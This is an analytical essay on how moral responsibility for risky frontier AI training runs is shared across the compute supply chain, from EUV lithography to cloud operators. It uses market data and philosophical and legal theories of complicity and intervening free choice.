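# Moral responsibility along the AI compute supply chain, from lithography to cloud

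## Who supplies the computing power behind a frontier AI model?

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable AI systems of its time. Producing one requires a frontier training run, a computation that lasts weeks or months on a very large cluster of specialized chips. The companies that decide to start these runs, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, are usually called AI labs. A lab makes little of the machinery it needs and buys or rents its computing power from a chain of other firms, including a Dutch company that makes machines for printing circuits, a Taiwanese chip factory, Korean memory makers, an American chip designer and the operators of very large data centers.

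Frontier models may also be dangerous. *On Labs and Fabs* (Aguirre, 2024), which maps 25 companies in this industry, lists cybersecurity threats and biological vulnerabilities among the risks. Some people fear a global catastrophe. If they are right, and a lab does wrong by running that risk, its suppliers may share the responsibility, because the lab could not train the model without them. How much responsibility each supplier bears, and what it should do about it, depends partly on its place in the chain.

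### From tin droplets to a training run

A lithography machine uses light to print a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer. The most advanced chips have features so small that printing them requires extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The machine makes this light by firing powerful lasers at microscopic droplets of tin tens of thousands of times a second. It steers the light with mirrors because most materials, including ordinary lenses, would absorb it.

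ASML of the Netherlands is the only company that sells extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. The OECD background note *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* names Nikon and Canon as the two other major lithography firms. Neither has made EUV work, and their existing machines are not precise enough to make AI chips.

The closest thing ASML has to a rival is a Chinese state project. A team that included former ASML engineers finished a prototype in Shenzhen in early 2025, according to The Tribune's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims*, which relays reporting by the Korea Herald. The prototype generates EUV light but has yet to produce a working chip. Beijing is aiming to reach that stage by 2028, people familiar with the project think 2030 is more realistic, and outside experts doubt that China can develop a viable machine within a decade. In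 autumn 2026 a Shanghai startup, Langdao Silex, exhibited its own EUV light source. It claims an output of just over 15 watts, while a commercial system needs about 500. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* reports that the startup never switched the device on at the fair, and that it seems to measure power at a point that gives a higher figure than ASML's method would. *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, an older brief from CSET, a Georgetown University think tank, gave China very little chance of building a competitive lithography industry within ten years, and nothing so far contradicts that forecast.

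A factory builds the chip on the printed wafer layer by layer. A foundry is a company that manufactures chips designed by other firms, and the dominant one is TSMC of Taiwan. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) puts TSMC's share of foundry revenue at 72.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026, and Counterpoint Research, another market tracker, puts it at 73 percent. The research firm IDC (2026) expects only 44 percent for the year, but it counts a wider market that includes companies making their own chips. These figures cover all kinds of chips. For accelerators, the chips built for training and running AI models, TSMC's leadership claimed a 99 percent share in 2024.

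Samsung and Intel are the obvious alternatives to TSMC. Both had chips of the newest "2-nanometer" generation on the market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). But one was a phone chip and the other a laptop chip, and Samsung, with 5.9 percent of foundry revenue, is still working to improve its yield, the fraction of chips on a wafer that function. A leading-edge plant also takes years to build. Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ…AI需要は｢減速の兆しなし｣* (2026) reports that TSMC has about 20 factories under construction around the world, but TrendForce found no free capacity in the second quarter on the production lines that AI chips use.

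An accelerator processes data faster than ordinary memory can deliver it, so memory makers stack memory chips into high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits beside the accelerator. Advanced packaging then joins the two into one unit. Three companies make nearly all HBM. EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) reports that SK hynix earned 50 percent of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33 percent and the American firm Micron 18 percent (the total is 101 because of rounding).

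Those shares can change quickly. One quarter earlier, SK hynix had 58 percent and Samsung had 21 percent. TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) reports that SK hynix had technical trouble with the newest generation, HBM4, while Samsung passed its customers' tests first and started shipping, which probably explains the change. *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (Kwon, 2026) reports an estimate by the investment bank Bernstein that Samsung overtook SK hynix in the third quarter, with HBM revenue of $8.7 billion against $7.6 billion. The estimate is an educated guess based on Korean export statistics. A newcomer would have a harder time than Samsung did. The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026) reports that the Chinese firm CXMT has 9 percent of the market for DRAM, the broader class of memory to which HBM belongs, but CXMT has no visible share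 in the HBM figures.

TSMC also does much of the packaging, using a process called CoWoS. IDC puts the target capacity for CoWoS at 125,000 wafers a month. Samsung and Intel have packaging lines too, and specialists such as ASE and Amkor package less advanced chips. There are few public figures on each company's share.

The companies that design AI accelerators do not own the factories that make them. The OECD cites an estimate that Nvidia had over 80 percent of the market for graphics processors used in AI in 2025. AMD is its most direct competitor, while Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta design accelerators for their own use. In China, Huawei had an estimated 28 percent of the market and Nvidia 54 percent. A new generation of chips comes out every year or two, which gives rivals frequent chances to compete on hardware. Nvidia's software is harder to displace because most AI developers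 work with CUDA, which Nvidia built for its own chips and which has in effect become the industry standard.

Thousands of accelerators then go into a data center, which connects them to work on one problem, powers them and cools them. Electricity is the data center's largest operating cost. By one estimate, training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, used 50 gigawatt-hours, about as much as San Francisco uses in three days. Many companies build data centers and many generate electricity, and none dominates either business worldwide, though a particular site may depend on a particular grid.

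Cloud operators rent out computing power to AI labs. The three largest, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, had over 60 percent of the world market for all cloud services, not only AI, in 2025. They are among the hyperscalers, the few companies that run data centers at the largest scale. A lab that has a dispute with one of them can switch to another supplier if chips are available. For example, Oracle signed a $300 billion deal to supply OpenAI, and smaller firms such as CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda rent out computing power only for AI.

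The lab is at the end of the chain. It chooses the model's design and the training data, and it decides to train the model. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) reports that the number of developers at what it calls the economic frontier, meaning the best combinations of quality and price on the market, rose from two to eight in three years.

The last column of the table below counts the sales on the shortest usual route from each supplier to a lab. The count for ASML is four, because ASML sells to TSMC, TSMC to Nvidia, Nvidia to a cloud operator, and the cloud operator to the lab. Only the lithography row has a published estimate of the time to replace. The other times are rough inferences from construction times, design cycles and recent shifts in market share, and they could be well off.

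| Step | Main firms | Market share | Nearest substitute | Time to replace | Steps to the training decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML | 100% (2025) | Chinese state project | 2028–2030 on Chinese hopes; more than ten years on outside experts' view | 4 |
| Fabrication | TSMC | 72.5% of foundry revenue (Q2 2026); 99% of accelerators (company claim, 2024) | Samsung, Intel | Several years | 3 |
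| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | 50%, 33%, 18% (Q2 2026) | Each other | A few months for part of one firm's supply; years for a newcomer | 3 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | No reliable figure | Samsung, Intel, ASE, Amkor | Unclear; probably a year or more | 3 |
| Accelerator design | Nvidia | Over 80% of AI graphics processors (2025) | AMD, Google, Huawei | One or two years for a chip, longer for the software | 2 |
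| Data centers and power | Many builders and utilities | No dominant firm | Another builder, site or grid | Varies with the site | 2 |
| Cloud | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | Over 60% together (2025, all cloud services) | Oracle, CoreWeave | Months, if a rival has chips free | 1 |
| Training | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others | Eight developers at the economic frontier (2026) | Another lab | Little or none | 0 |

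### The premise about risk

A supplier does nothing wrong merely by having a large market share. It can be complicit only in something that is itself wrong, so the whole inquiry depends on the premise that training a frontier model wrongfully imposes a risk of catastrophe on other people.

Some moral criticism of the chip industry doesn't depend on how the chips are used. Arnez-Jordan, Ullstein and colleagues (2026) held a two-day workshop with experts from universities, industry and government. In *Hardware is an AI Ethics Problem*, they argue that AI ethics has to include how the hardware is made. Their concerns are toxic chemicals in factories, forced labor in mines, emissions, and supply chains so opaque that nobody is held accountable for these harms. A chipmaker that poisons its workers wrongs them directly. With catastrophic risk, the lab creates the danger, and a supplier is involved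 only through the lab.

The case for the premise starts from consent. A lab that trains a more capable model than any before it exposes everyone alive to some chance of disaster, and hardly any of them have agreed to it. Imposing a grave risk on people without their consent or a reason good enough to justify it to them plausibly wrongs them, even if the disaster never comes.

However, people impose risks on strangers whenever they drive a car or run a chemical plant, and others rightly accept this when the chance of harm is small, the precautions are sensible and the benefits are widely shared. A defender of training can add that nobody knows the probability of catastrophe, that one more training run may barely change it, and that a careful lab that abstains could leave frontier development to a careless one.

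Suppliers such as ASML and TSMC can be blamed for contributing to a frontier training run only if the run itself is wrong, however much the lab depends on them. Some runs may well be wrong and others not, since a run with strong safeguards is easier to justify than a run with none.

### Blame for the past, duty in the present

If the premise holds, one can ask whether a supplier is to blame for what it has already done and whether it has a duty to act now. Blame depends on what the firm knew at the time and what else it could have done. A duty to act depends on what the firm can do now and what it would have to give up to do it.

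A firm can be blameless for past training runs and still have a responsibility regarding future ones. If ASML delivered a machine to Taiwan before anybody there had orders for large AI clusters, it would be hard to blame ASML for the training runs that later depended on that machine. But ASML's *Strategic report*, part of its annual report for 2025, describes a business of "hardware, software and services", so the company still deals with its customers after delivery and may have some influence over them. If ASML now has good reason to believe that the chips go into wrongful training runs, its past innocence doesn't settle what it should do next year.

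A supplier can also deserve blame but have little leverage, meaning little practical ability to change what a customer does. Suppose a cloud operator knowingly hosts a reckless training run, and the lab moves to a competitor after the run finishes. The operator deserves blame for its part in that run and must not do the same for the next lab that asks, but it has lost most of its leverage over the lab that left.

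### Harder to replace, and further from the decision

The table presents a puzzle because the firms nearer the top are harder to replace but further from the decision to train a model. If one lab stops training, several others continue, and a lab that loses its cloud operator can switch to another. Losing Nvidia would hurt for at least a year or two, and losing TSMC would hurt for longer. Without ASML, which is four sales away from the decision to train, nobody could currently build new machines for making the most advanced chips.

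Two common views about responsibility conflict here. One is that people are more responsible for an outcome the more it depends on them, which puts more of the responsibility on ASML. The other is that responsibility weakens with distance, especially when other people make free choices in between, which puts more of it on the lab. The lab's position is as awkward as ASML's, because although it alone decides to train the model, it can argue with some justification that a competitor would have trained a similar one anyway.

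Memory is the clearest exception to this pattern. SK hynix is as far from the lab as TSMC, but when it had trouble with HBM4, Samsung made up part of the shortfall within a quarter. Losing all three memory makers at once would be much harder to make up for. Power companies and data-center builders are as close to the lab as Nvidia but much easier to replace, except where electricity is short. The OECD observes that many levels of the chain have a single leading firm, while levels with mature technology tend to have a handful of similar competitors. This suggests that how easily a supplier can be replaced depends on the age of its technology as well as its place in the chain.

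A company's distance from a model is also hard to measure. Google designs its own accelerators, runs its own cloud and trains its own models, so it occupies several rows of the table at once. Companies also have financial ties that a count of sales misses. ASML owns a stake in Mistral, a French lab. Nvidia has invested in CoreWeave and must buy, through 2032, any computing capacity that CoreWeave fails to sell. Amazon put another $4 billion into Anthropic in November 2024, when Anthropic named Amazon's cloud its primary training partner. Aguirre examined 300 pairs of companies in 2024 and found that such partnerships were especially common between labs and cloud firms. A company that owns part of a lab is closer to the lab's decisions than its row in the table suggests, although a small stake may give it no say over what the lab trains.

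## How can being essential and being remote be measured morally?

If a supplier shares the blame for a frontier training run, it is being blamed for its part in what another company does, which philosophers call complicity. In *On Complicity and Compromise*, Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin (2013) try to work out how much blame an act of complicity deserves. Their method includes separate measures of how essential and how remote a contribution is. Their main cases come from humanitarian work, such as the aid organizations in Rwandan refugee camps controlled by the perpetrators of the 1994 genocide. Those organizations were in a position somewhat like a chip supplier's, since they provided something useful and some of it helped people who were doing wrong.

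### Four factors in blame

Lepora and Goodin make blame a function of how bad the main wrong is, how responsible the contributor is for its own act, how much that act contributes, and how far the contributor shares the wrongdoer's purpose. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, an online summary of the book, writes the formula out like this:

Blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

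The result is what philosophers call pro tanto blame. It counts against the contributor, but other reasons can outweigh it, and complicity may still be the best option in a bad situation.

The badness of a frontier training run lies in exposing people to a risk of catastrophe. It can be large even if no disaster follows, because Lepora and Goodin judge acts by what one could reasonably expect at the time. The badness factor also leaves out how guilty the wrongdoer is. In one of their examples, Sam threatens to kill Jim's wife unless Jim shoots a woman. Jim does the worse thing, but he acts under duress, so Sam is more to blame. Similarly, a cloud operator could be more to blame than the lab it serves if the lab had a good excuse and the operator had none.

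A contributor's responsibility depends on whether it acted voluntarily, knew it was contributing, and knew it was contributing to a wrong. If any of these is missing, responsibility is zero, and so is blame, because the formula multiplies both of its terms by responsibility. But ignorance does not excuse a contributor that could and should have found out, which matters a great deal for a contract chipmaker.

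Suppliers will usually score low on shared purpose, since they want to be paid, but that doesn't clear them of complicity. Lepora and Goodin imagine a doctor who, for a huge fee, prescribes sleeping drugs to a woman, knowing that she will secretly give them to her husband so that she can see her lover. The doctor would be delighted if she lost the prescription and had to pay for another, but is still complicit. A company that sells chips for a reckless training run, and would be just as happy if the customer used them to forecast the weather, is in much the same position.

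The threshold for having what Lepora and Goodin call "a case to answer" is low. A supplier meets it by knowingly and voluntarily contributing to a wrong, though it may have a good answer. English criminal law is blunter, because an 1861 statute quoted in *Against Accomplice Liability* (Kaiserman 2021) lets a court punish anyone who aids a serious crime as if they had committed it. Kaiserman wants the law to abandon accomplice liability altogether.

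The contribution factor is the most complicated of the four. It includes centrality, which measures how essential a contribution is, and proximity, which measures how remote it is. It also includes whether the act is reversible, when it happens, what part the contributor played in the planning, and how closely the act responds to what the wrongdoer does.

Reversibility and planning both affect a supplier's moral responsibility. ASML can't easily take back a machine once it is in Taiwan, whereas a cloud operator can cut off a customer. Lepora and Goodin argue that an irreversible act can have a strong influence even from far away, because it may lock in the steps that follow. They also compare two scientists working on a nuclear bomb, one who helps draw up the plan and one who does a paid technical job to somebody else's specification. Both are complicit, but their roles are very different.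 A cloud operator that designs a cluster with a lab has some of the planner's role, while ASML has very little of it.

### Centrality

A contribution is "definitely essential" if the wrong could not happen without it in any of the ways it might happen. It is "potentially essential" if it is necessary in some of those ways. A backup assassin is potentially essential because the first assassin's gun might jam, and this remains true even if the gun works. Centrality turns the distinction into a matter of degree. Suppose there are N possible routes to the wrong, and the contribution is necessary on M of them. After weighting each route by its probability, one gets:

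Centrality = total probability of the M routes ÷ total probability of all N routes

The table below applies this to a frontier training run. The numbers are invented, and "Cloud X" stands for one particular cloud operator.

| Route | Needs EUV machines | Needs Nvidia chips | Needs Cloud X | Probability (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes | 25% |
| B | Yes | Yes | No | 45% |
| C | Yes | No | Yes | 5% |
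| D | Yes | No | No | 20% |
| E | No | No | No | 5% |

Routes A to D need EUV machines, so ASML's centrality is 95 percent. Nvidia's is 70 percent, from routes A and B, and Cloud X's is 30 percent, from routes A and C. These figures total 195 percent because a single run can need all three suppliers, so they are not shares of a fixed amount of blame. Dividing responsibility among several firms requires a different kind of formula.

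These figures depend heavily on what counts as a separate route. A review of Gregory Mellema's book *Complicity and Moral Accountability* discusses a dealer who sells a rifle to an assassin when other dealers would have sold a similar one. The dealer makes a difference to the killing in one sense but not in another. He is necessary if the route is defined as "buy from this dealer", but not if it is defined as "buy from whichever dealer will sell".

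The figure for Cloud X is ambiguous in the same way. If Cloud X refused to host frontier runs and nine out of ten of the runs that would have used it went ahead elsewhere, it would be necessary for only 3 percent of runs, not 30. If one in ten of the runs that would have used EUV machines could proceed without them, ASML's figure would fall only from 95 percent to 85.5. The stricter count seems better because the measure is meant to identify what the wrong depends on. This count also makes the gap between ASML and the cloud operator much wider.

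The score also depends on which act one measures. ASML's whole output may be necessary on nearly every route, while any single machine it ships is necessary on almost none. The ratio leaves out the magnitude of a contribution, although Lepora and Goodin say that centrality depends on magnitude as well as on the probability that the contribution is essential. A company making a cheap part that every chip factory needs would therefore score as high as ASML.

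### Five things that distance can mean

Lepora and Goodin use "proximity" to mean an act's place in the chain of causes that leads to the wrong. Proximity matters, they explain, because an act is less certain to lead to the wrong when many "chance and choice nodes" still lie ahead, and this reduces the contributor's responsibility.

If distance excuses a supplier only by making the outcome uncertain, it does little to excuse ASML. Four sales separate ASML from the lab, but some of the chips made with its machines will almost certainly go into frontier training runs. To excuse ASML, distance would have to matter for some other reason, and the word can mean at least five things: the number of steps, the time that passes, the free choices of other people, how specific the supplier's knowledge is, and how much control it has.

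The number of steps can't matter much in itself. If TSMC started selling through a reseller, ASML would be five sales from the lab instead of four, and nobody would think it any less responsible. Time is similar. Somebody who plants a bomb with a ten-year timer is as much to blame as somebody who sets it for ten minutes. Steps and years are only rough signs of how hard the outcome is to predict and how many people get a chance to prevent it.

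The free choices of other people are a better candidate for a measure of remoteness. Someone who freely decides to do wrong plausibly takes on responsibility that would otherwise fall on people earlier in the supply chain, but we would need a separate argument to show that a lab's decision does this for its suppliers.

Knowledge matters because a firm doesn't deserve blame for what it couldn't have known. But Lepora and Goodin already count knowledge under responsibility, so counting it again as distance would excuse remote suppliers twice for the same ignorance.

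Suppliers also differ in how specific their knowledge is. ASML can know that some of its customers' chips will train frontier models without knowing which chips, while a cloud operator may know the customer and the size of the cluster. A gun dealer who is certain that one of his hundred customers is a murderer, but can't tell which one, can avoid arming the murderer only by turning away all hundred. Vague knowledge makes refusing a greater burden, and this is probably the main reason it weakens blame. If so, specificity matters mainly because it indicates how great a burden it would be to act otherwise.

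Control, the ability to stop or change what happens next, matters in itself, especially to what a firm should do now. A cloud operator can shut down a training run already under way, but ASML can't, though it may have some leverage over the factories that will make the next generation of chips. A firm can also have control without knowledge; for example, a power company can cut the electricity to a training run it has never heard of.

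### Why the two measures don't combine

On Lepora and Goodin's account, a contributor is more to blame the more central or proximate its act is, but the account doesn't say how to weigh centrality against proximity. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* lists both among the inputs to contribution without giving either a weight. The list of inputs also varies slightly: in *On complicity and compromise: a précis*, a short article about their book, Lepora and Goodin also mention the frequency of a contribution, which would count against a supplier that makes regular deliveries.

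Without weights, and with everything else equal, one can rank one supplier above another only if it scores higher on one measure and at least as high on the other. TSMC is as far from the lab as SK hynix and harder to replace, so it contributes more. ASML, Nvidia and Cloud X fall in opposite orders on the two measures, so one can't rank any of them against another on this account.

One could try to fix this by counting a contribution for less with each sale between the supplier and the lab. The next table multiplies the invented centralities above by a fixed fraction for each sale.

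| Fraction kept at each step | ASML (95%, 4 steps) | Nvidia (70%, 2 steps) | Cloud X (30%, 1 step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | **0.62** | 0.57 | 0.27 |
| 50% | 0.06 | **0.18** | 0.15 |
| One third | 0.01 | 0.08 | **0.10** |

A different company comes first in each row. ASML comes first if more than about 86 percent of the contribution remains after each step, Cloud X comes first if less than about 43 percent does, and Nvidia comes first in between. Lepora and Goodin give no reason to prefer any of these numbers, and if the number of steps is only a proxy for something else, discounting by it is a mistake.

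This is a smaller problem for the book than for anyone trying to rank suppliers. Its abstract calls the formula a "decision heuristic", and a rule of thumb doesn't have to settle every comparison. Hugo Slim (2013), reviewing the book for *Ethics & International Affairs*, found the framework "a bit clunky" but thought it would help organizations think through their options. He also expected some readers to find its approach too liberal or too consequentialist, meaning too willing to excuse complicity for the sake of good results.

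The *Journal of Medical Ethics* published a mostly friendly exchange about the book. Calain's *Response to 'On Complicity and Compromise'* (2017) praised the book's precision, and Marks (2017), in *The ethics of compromise*, chose not to respond to Lepora and Goodin's précis. Shue (2017), in *Complicity and torture*, agreed that it can sometimes be right to contribute to a wrong. Lepora and Goodin had argued that a doctor should respect a torture victim's request for treatment, even if this makes the doctor complicit in the torture, but Shue pointed out that torture can destroy the victim's capacity to make such a decision.

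Lepora and Goodin answered in *On complicity and compromise: a reply* (2016) that a doctor who refused on those grounds would abandon the victim. The refusal might also reinforce the torturers' message that the victim is like an infant, which would make the doctor complicit in another way. Shue's objection concerns the victim's consent and does not challenge the measures of contribution. The reply is relevant to suppliers because it shows that refusing to help can also further a wrong. For example, a cloud operator that drops a lab as a customer might send it to a host that asks fewer questions.

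### Kutz: taking part

In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz bases responsibility on intentional participation in what a group does, rather than on how much difference each person makes. One of his main examples is the firebombing of Dresden in 1945. Hundreds of planes took part, and the firestorm would probably have been just as bad with one plane fewer, but Kutz holds each airman accountable because each intentionally did his part.

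Lepora and Goodin think they can explain the Dresden case without giving up on causes. They argue that a contribution that made no difference can still be potentially essential, like the backup assassin's. They add that the pilots' acts together were the bombing, so the pilots were joint wrongdoers, not just helpers. Their main objection is that Kutz conflates participating in a wrong with contributing to it. They point out that a donor to a Boy Scout troop contributes to its project without joining the troop. The review of Mellema's book similarly criticizes Kutz for bringing the puzzles of group action into the subject too early.

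For Kutz, ASML's accountability depends on whether it intentionally takes part in training frontier models, and hardly at all on its being the only seller of EUV machines. ASML certainly works with TSMC on making chips, but it is hard to argue that it takes part in a particular lab's training run. A cloud operator that builds a cluster for one lab and keeps it working throughout the run is much more plausibly a participant, particularly if it is a declared partner, as Amazon is of Anthropic. The operator also couldn't defend itself by saying that another cloud would have hosted the run, because its accountability doesn't depend on whether its contribution made a difference.

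*Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing* (Lawson, 2013) extends Kutz's principle to everyone who knowingly participates in a collective harm, even if they fail to contribute to it. The extended principle could cover ASML, but only if selling machines to a chip factory counts as participating in what labs later do with the chips.

Kutz's view explains well why being replaceable is a poor excuse for someone who joins a collective effort, but it is less useful for judging suppliers that sell to everyone without joining any such effort. Lepora and Goodin's example of the paid doctor shows why a supplier shouldn't be able to escape responsibility just by taking no interest in what its customers are doing.

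### Young: who is able to change things

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young developed her social connection model partly by thinking about sweatshops. Shoppers, clothing brands and factory owners all help to keep sweatshops going, often while following the accepted rules, and it can be hard to trace a particular worker's mistreatment to any one shopper. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), Young argues that everyone who contributes to such a system shares a responsibility to change it, mainly by acting together. This responsibility is forward-looking and doesn't imply blame.

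Young names four considerations that help people work out what they should do about a structural injustice. Power is their ability to influence the system, privilege is how much they benefit from it, interest is their stake in changing it, and collective ability is how easily they can act together through existing groups or relationships. Distance is not one of the four and matters only where it reduces someone's power.

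Under Young's model, ASML has a demanding responsibility. It profits from the demand for AI chips, every maker of the most advanced chips depends on it, and it works closely with a small number of customers. Its interests are mixed, since its employees would suffer in a catastrophe like everyone else, but its revenue depends on more factories being built. Under this model, ASML should use its position to press for safer training, perhaps together with TSMC and governments, even though it has never dealt with a lab directly.

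A single cloud operator has less power because a lab can switch to another. But if the three largest operators all adopted the same safety terms, a lab that objected would have fewer alternatives. An operator that says it can achieve nothing alone therefore has a reason to approach its competitors, as far as competition law allows, rather than do nothing.

Young's model doesn't fit frontier training perfectly. She designed it for harms that arise from many people's ordinary behavior, whereas an identifiable company decides to start a training run. In such cases, she meant the model to supplement ordinary blame, not replace it. Her four considerations also have no weights, so, like Lepora and Goodin's formula, they can't rank suppliers.

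Martha Nussbaum, in her foreword to Young's book, objects to separating forward-looking responsibility from blame. She argues that someone who keeps ignoring a responsibility to act eventually deserves blame for ignoring it. By that reasoning, ASML could be blameless for every training run so far and still become blameworthy by doing nothing about the next ones.

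## Does a lab's free decision to train cut off its suppliers' responsibility?

An AI lab's suppliers can say that they only sold it a product and that the lab decided what to do with it. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave this defense its best-known form in *Causation in the Law*. They held that when one person creates a situation and a second person exploits it, the second person's act normally relieves the first of criminal responsibility, as long as the act is "free, deliberate, and informed" and the two aren't acting together. Lawyers call such an act a *novus actus interveniens*, Latin for "new intervening act".

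A frontier training run seems to fit this description well. The lab's managers know what they are buying, nobody forces them to train a model, and ASML has no part in their plans.

*Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), an article in the *Cambridge Law Journal*, traces the principle to the idea that an action governed by one person's will can't also be somebody else's doing. The criminal lawyer Glanville Williams illustrated this with a kettle. Someone who puts a kettle on the stove causes the water to boil, but someone who talks a friend into a crime doesn't cause the crime in that sense, however persuasive he is, because the friend makes up his own mind. On this view, ASML doesn't cause a lab to train a model either, because the lab's managers decide for themselves.

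### The man who supplied the heroin

The leading English case is *R v Kennedy (No 2)*, decided in 2007 by the House of Lords, then the country's highest court. Marco Bosque, who lived in the same hostel as Kennedy, asked him for "a bit to make him sleep". Kennedy prepared a dose of heroin and handed Bosque the syringe. Bosque injected himself and died.

The Lords held that Kennedy was not guilty of manslaughter. *Causing trouble* (2007), a commentary on a New Zealand criminal law blog, quotes their reasoning at length. The law treats informed adults of sound mind as able to make their own decisions, so Kennedy did not cause Bosque to take the drug, even though he supplied it and filled the syringe. Asked when a supplier is guilty of manslaughter in a case like this, the Lords answered, "In the case of a fully-informed and responsible adult, never." They also overruled a decision against a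 man who had held a belt tight around a drug user's arm during the injection. If that much help leaves the user as the only cause of his death, then selling a lithography machine to a chip factory surely doesn't make ASML the cause of a training run.

However, Kennedy escaped liability for manslaughter partly for a reason that doesn't apply to AI suppliers. Someone who doesn't cause a crime can still be guilty as an accomplice to it, but using heroin is not a crime in the UK, so Bosque had committed no offense for Kennedy to be an accomplice to. *Causing trouble* points out that most countries do ban drug use, and that in those countries the same facts would make the supplier guilty of assisting an offense, which could be enough for manslaughter. The case against AI suppliers assumes that the lab does wrong, so there is a wrong for the suppliers to be accomplices to. Bosque also risked only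 his own life, whereas a training run endangers people who had no say in it.

Williams thought the law needs a category of accomplices because a free choice breaks the causal chain. "Principals cause, accomplices encourage (or otherwise influence) or help," he wrote. So even on the strictest version of the principle, the lab's free decision shows only that ASML didn't train the model, and ASML may still have been wrong to help.

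The principle also has exceptions that might apply to a lab. The Lords mentioned duress, necessity, deception and mistake. A lab that sincerely but wrongly believes its training run is safe is mistaken about what matters most, so its decision is arguably not informed. A lab that trains because it fears a competitor will get there first could claim, less convincingly, that its decision wasn't free.

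If only informed decisions cut off a supplier's responsibility, then, oddly, a supplier has a better excuse when its customer knows exactly how dangerous the run is than when the customer has made an honest error. A defender of the principle could reply that a supplier that doesn't know about the error has its own ignorance as an excuse. That is true, but the excuse then depends on what the supplier knows rather than on the lab's free decision.

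### Causing a voluntary act

Courts don't apply the principle consistently either. *Novus Actus and Beyond* describes a police officer who shoots at a gunman and kills the hostage the gunman is using as a shield. The officer fires deliberately and may even be liable for negligence, but the gunman is still responsible for the death. In *Blaue*, the victim of an attack made a considered decision to refuse a blood transfusion for religious reasons, and the attacker was still responsible for her death.

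In *Wallace*, the article's most striking case, a woman poured acid over her former lover while he slept. He survived with constant pain and wounds that wouldn't heal, and for a long time he hoped to get better. When his doctors ruled that out, he asked for euthanasia in Belgium, where it was legal, and they gave him a lethal injection. The trial judge thought these free decisions ruled out a murder charge. The Court of Appeal disagreed and told the judge to ask the jury whether the victim's suicide had been reasonably foreseeable at the time of the attack. The jury did not convict the attacker of murder, but she received a life sentence for causing grievous bodily harm with intent.

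In "Causing Voluntary Actions" (1966), an early response to Hart and Honoré, the philosopher Joel Feinberg saw nothing mysterious in one person causing another's voluntary act. People often prompt others to act, and whose act it is depends on how much prompting is needed. If the slightest nudge is enough, the second person's own character explains most of the act, and the act is mainly his. If it takes an overwhelming push, the act belongs to the first person too. Feinberg also proposed replacing Hart and Honoré's principle with the principle that the more "expectable" a person's behavior is, whether or not it is voluntary, the less likely it is to break the causal connection.

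Feinberg's two ideas support opposite conclusions about AI suppliers. Labs need very little encouragement to train larger models, so by the trigger test the decision is the lab's own. But when a lab has rented thousands of accelerators for training, using them for that purpose is about as expectable as an action can be.

Expectability seems a better guide here than the trigger test, which depends on who supplied the motive, because chip companies mostly supply the means. We blame someone who hands a loaded gun to a man already eager to shoot his neighbor, even though doing so adds nothing to the man's motive. Feinberg never defined "expectable" precisely, but *Novus Actus and Beyond* suggests that it covers both what people generally do and what the first person had special reason to expect. A cloud operator that has read a lab's plans therefore has more reason to expect the lab's decision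 to train than one that knows only that AI labs train models.

Blomberg (2023) goes further than Feinberg in *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action*, arguing that one person can be fully to blame for what another freely does. In one of his two main cases, Stringer wants Mouzone dead, so he shoots at him with an 80 percent chance of killing him. In the other, Stringer tells Omar, truthfully, that Mouzone murdered the person Omar loved. Stringer knows there is an 80 percent chance that Omar will then kill Mouzone, and Omar freely does.

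In both cases, Stringer directly controls only his own body, moving his finger in one and his tongue and lips in the other. Whether Mouzone dies then depends on things outside Stringer's direct control, and each time he dies in the way Stringer intended. Blomberg concludes that Stringer is equally to blame for both killings. Omar is also fully to blame for the one he commits, since more than one person can be fully to blame for the same killing.

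Some of Blomberg's opponents think one person can be responsible for another's act only if the two have a special relationship. David Atenasio, for example, thinks the first person must have authorized the second to act on his behalf. By that standard no supplier is responsible for a training run, because labs don't train models on behalf of suppliers such as TSMC. But Omar doesn't act on Stringer's behalf either, and it is hard to believe that this makes Stringer less guilty.

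A more important limitation of the argument for AI suppliers is that Stringer intends the killing, while chip companies presumably don't want a catastrophe and may not care whether a particular model gets trained. Blomberg finds it plausible that someone who recklessly or negligently brings about another person's wrongdoing is also to blame for it, but less than fully. If so, a supplier is less to blame than Stringer because of its different state of mind, not because the lab chooses freely.

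### Do accomplices cause anything?

Some legal theorists agree that accomplices are responsible but deny that they cause the wrong. The American criminal law scholar Sanford Kadish defended this position in "Complicity, Cause, and Blame" (1985). He argued that a free act has no cause in the sense that matters for responsibility, so the law of complicity has to derive an accomplice's guilt from the guilt of the person who commits the crime.

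Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and Causality*, denies that a principal's free choice leaves a causal gap between an accomplice and the wrong. When somebody pays a hitman, the killing is a straightforward consequence of the payment. The hitman could change his mind, but Gardner thinks this is causally no different from the wind changing after someone throws a ball. The client contributes to the death through the hitman, but only the hitman kills. Gardner therefore distinguishes the causal contribution of principals, who bring about wrongs themselves, from that of accomplices, who contribute by influencing what principals do.

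Kadish used the word "nonproxyable" for actions that one can't perform through somebody else, such as eating. Gardner extends the term to killing, torturing and many other wrongs. If a parent leaves a toddler locked in the house without food for a month, the parent kills the child. But if the parent fails to stop someone else from poisoning the child, the poisoner is the killer and the parent is at most an accomplice.

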